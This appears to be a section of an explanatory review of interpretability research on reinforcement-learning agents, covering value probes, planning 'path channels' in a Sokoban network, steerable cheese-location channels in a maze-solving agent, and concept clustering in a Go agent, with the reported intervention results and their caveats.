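Even if the critic plays no part in choosing moves, the policy might compute something like a value internally. Researchers usually look for one by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts the return from the policy's activations. But a probe can fit well even if the policy never computes a value. In Pong, for example, the ball's position and direction already predict who will win the point, so the probe could combine them into a value itself.

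A researcher could make the test harder by placing the paddle farther and farther from an approaching ball and checking that the probe's output falls as a miss becomes more likely. They could also shift the policy's activations in the direction that raises the probe's value estimate. If the agent's moves stay the same, the policy probably isn't using the quantity that the probe estimates. A probe fitted to real returns also learns to predict what actually happens in the game, which may differ from anything the policy represents.

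A policy also has less need than a critic to compute a value, because it only has to select the better action. A Pong policy can work without using the score, for example, while a critic may need the score to predict how many points remain.

### Planned paths in a Sokoban network

Researchers have traced in unusual detail how a Sokoban policy compares its options. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained on 10×10 levels with a model-free actor-critic algorithm. The network has 96 internal channels, each a grid that lines up with the level after a small shift. The researchers identified 59 of them as "path channels", which store where the boxes and the agent will go.

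If a box is going to move two squares down and then two to the right, the channels for "box down" are active on the first two squares of its route and those for "box right" on the next two. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The network builds a plan in several stages:

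1. **Starting points.** Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on the squares around them.
2. **Extension.** Other weights copy this activation one square further, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Continuing straight has stronger weights than turning, so the path mostly turns when it can't go on.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. It spreads back along a path that has hit a dead end and erases it, so another path can form.
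4. **Choice.** When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The channels for the agent's movement then copy the planned pushes and add the agent's path to the box. A few other channels pick out the next move from this route and pass it to the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by editing the channels. In some tests, they erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute it from the current screen. In others, they rewrote the channels to indicate a different move:

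| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory of all 59 path channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Erase the memory of 37 random path channels | Falls by 41.3% |
| Erase the memory of the 37 other channels | Falls by 10.5% |
| Rewrite the box-movement channels | Agent makes the new move in 86.3% of cases |
| Rewrite the agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Rewrite the channels for the next move | 98.9% or 99.7%, depending on the type of channel |

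The highest figures are the least informative, since the channels for the next move come just before the output. The box-movement result is better evidence because the edit has to pass through several more stages to affect the move. The agent-movement figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also counted cases where it was. None of these edits shows that the agent would follow a new plan for many steps. The results from erasing the agent's memory suggest that it relies on plans from earlier steps, because it often failed even though it still received the whole level as input.

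Earlier researchers had fitted probes that predicted the moves from the same network's activations. Editing the activations according to the probes for box moves changed the agent's move in 82.5% of cases, compared with only 20.7% for the probes for the agent's own moves. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also relied on channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the path channels. A probe can use such a channel to predict a move even if the channel does nothing to cause it.

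They tested the pruning stage by making the negative activation at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. In cases from 512 levels where a plan had been fading next to a negative square, the edit stopped the fading 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% of the time for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation in those channels also comes from competition between directions.

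Changing the weights is a further test because it alters the planning process rather than a single plan. On large levels, activation faded before the two ends of a path could meet. The original network solved a family of zigzag levels only up to 15×15. After the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2, it solved them up to 25×25. Larger increases could make the plans unstable.

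### A ranking that is not the critic's

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that path activations resemble action values, because they determine which of the competing moves the agent makes and carry information back from targets and obstacles. But the activations don't estimate the return. Each step in this game reduces the return by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, yet the activations don't weaken to reflect this.

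The network still usually takes the shorter path, because the two ends of that path meet sooner. To separate speed from length, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activation. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

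A critic that had learned the step penalty would give the shorter path a higher value, and a researcher might conclude that the agent takes short paths to avoid the penalty. That would predict its moves in most ordinary levels, but it would describe the wrong mechanism and fail in the test with two unfinished paths. (The researchers think the critic may work by counting active squares in the path channels, but they didn't test this.)

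Four more networks trained from other random seeds developed similar path channels and extension weights, so the design is not peculiar to one training run. However, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the editing experiments on only one network, and they can't yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Networks that don't plan this way can also store a target on an internal map. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a PPO agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

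The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, this changed the move in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The changes in the latter case suggest that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

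The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, at the point in a cheese channel that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was easier to redirect towards squares near its usual route to the top right than towards squares far from that route.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures describe single moves, not the chance of reaching the square. With a probability of 0.647 for every move, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square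 worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

Mini and colleagues recorded how the agent's activations differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A researcher who had only tried adding it might have concluded that the difference was irrelevant to the agent's choice.

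In about 5,000 mazes, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. An accurate critic's estimate would not predict this effect, because the return depends on the number of steps. Cheese just behind a long wall can therefore attract the agent even when the long route to it makes the return low.

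### A concept used often may matter little

The edits to the Sokoban and maze networks changed features that the original policies had learned to use. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) instead builds a new policy around features taken from a trained agent. For Go on a 7×7 board, it assigns each position to one of 64 clusters, which Pravetz calls concepts, based on the internal numbers the agent computes from that position. The new policy then learns to choose moves knowing only which concept the position belongs to.

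To test whether the concepts affect the moves, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the concept in each with five alternatives in turn. The new policy's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. This can't show that the original agent used these concepts, because the new policy has no other information about the position.

In Go, the new policy won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original PPO agent. This is weak evidence that the clusters capture what the original agent needs, because GnuGo is easy to exploit on such a small board. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games even though it put every position it met into the same concept and so had just one fixed strategy. In Breakout, the same method reduced a PPO agent's score from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz attributes this drop to the clusters losing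 information about the ball's movement, which the original agent evidently used.

Pravetz also measured how much each concept contributes to winning. Whenever a given concept came up, the policy played a random legal move instead of its own. Without this change, it won every game:

| Concept | Share of positions | Fall in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 48.2 |
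| C29 | 6.3% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 7.2 |

C47 is the most common concept, but removing it hurts play no more than removing C29, which is about a fifth as common. Relative to how often each comes up, C16 matters about 11 times as much as C47. How often a concept is used therefore doesn't measure its importance. An agent can spend a third of the game in positions where most moves are good enough and lose because of a mistake in a much rarer kind of position. For the same reason, a channel or attention head that is active in most states isn't necessarily the one that most affects the result.

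These losses depend on the test as well as the concept. Grouping the same data from a different random start gives noticeably different clusters, so another run might split C16 into two clusters and divide its importance between them. The losses also depend on the opponent. GnuGo may fail to exploit random moves in C47 positions, and the most common concept could matter a great deal against a stronger player.
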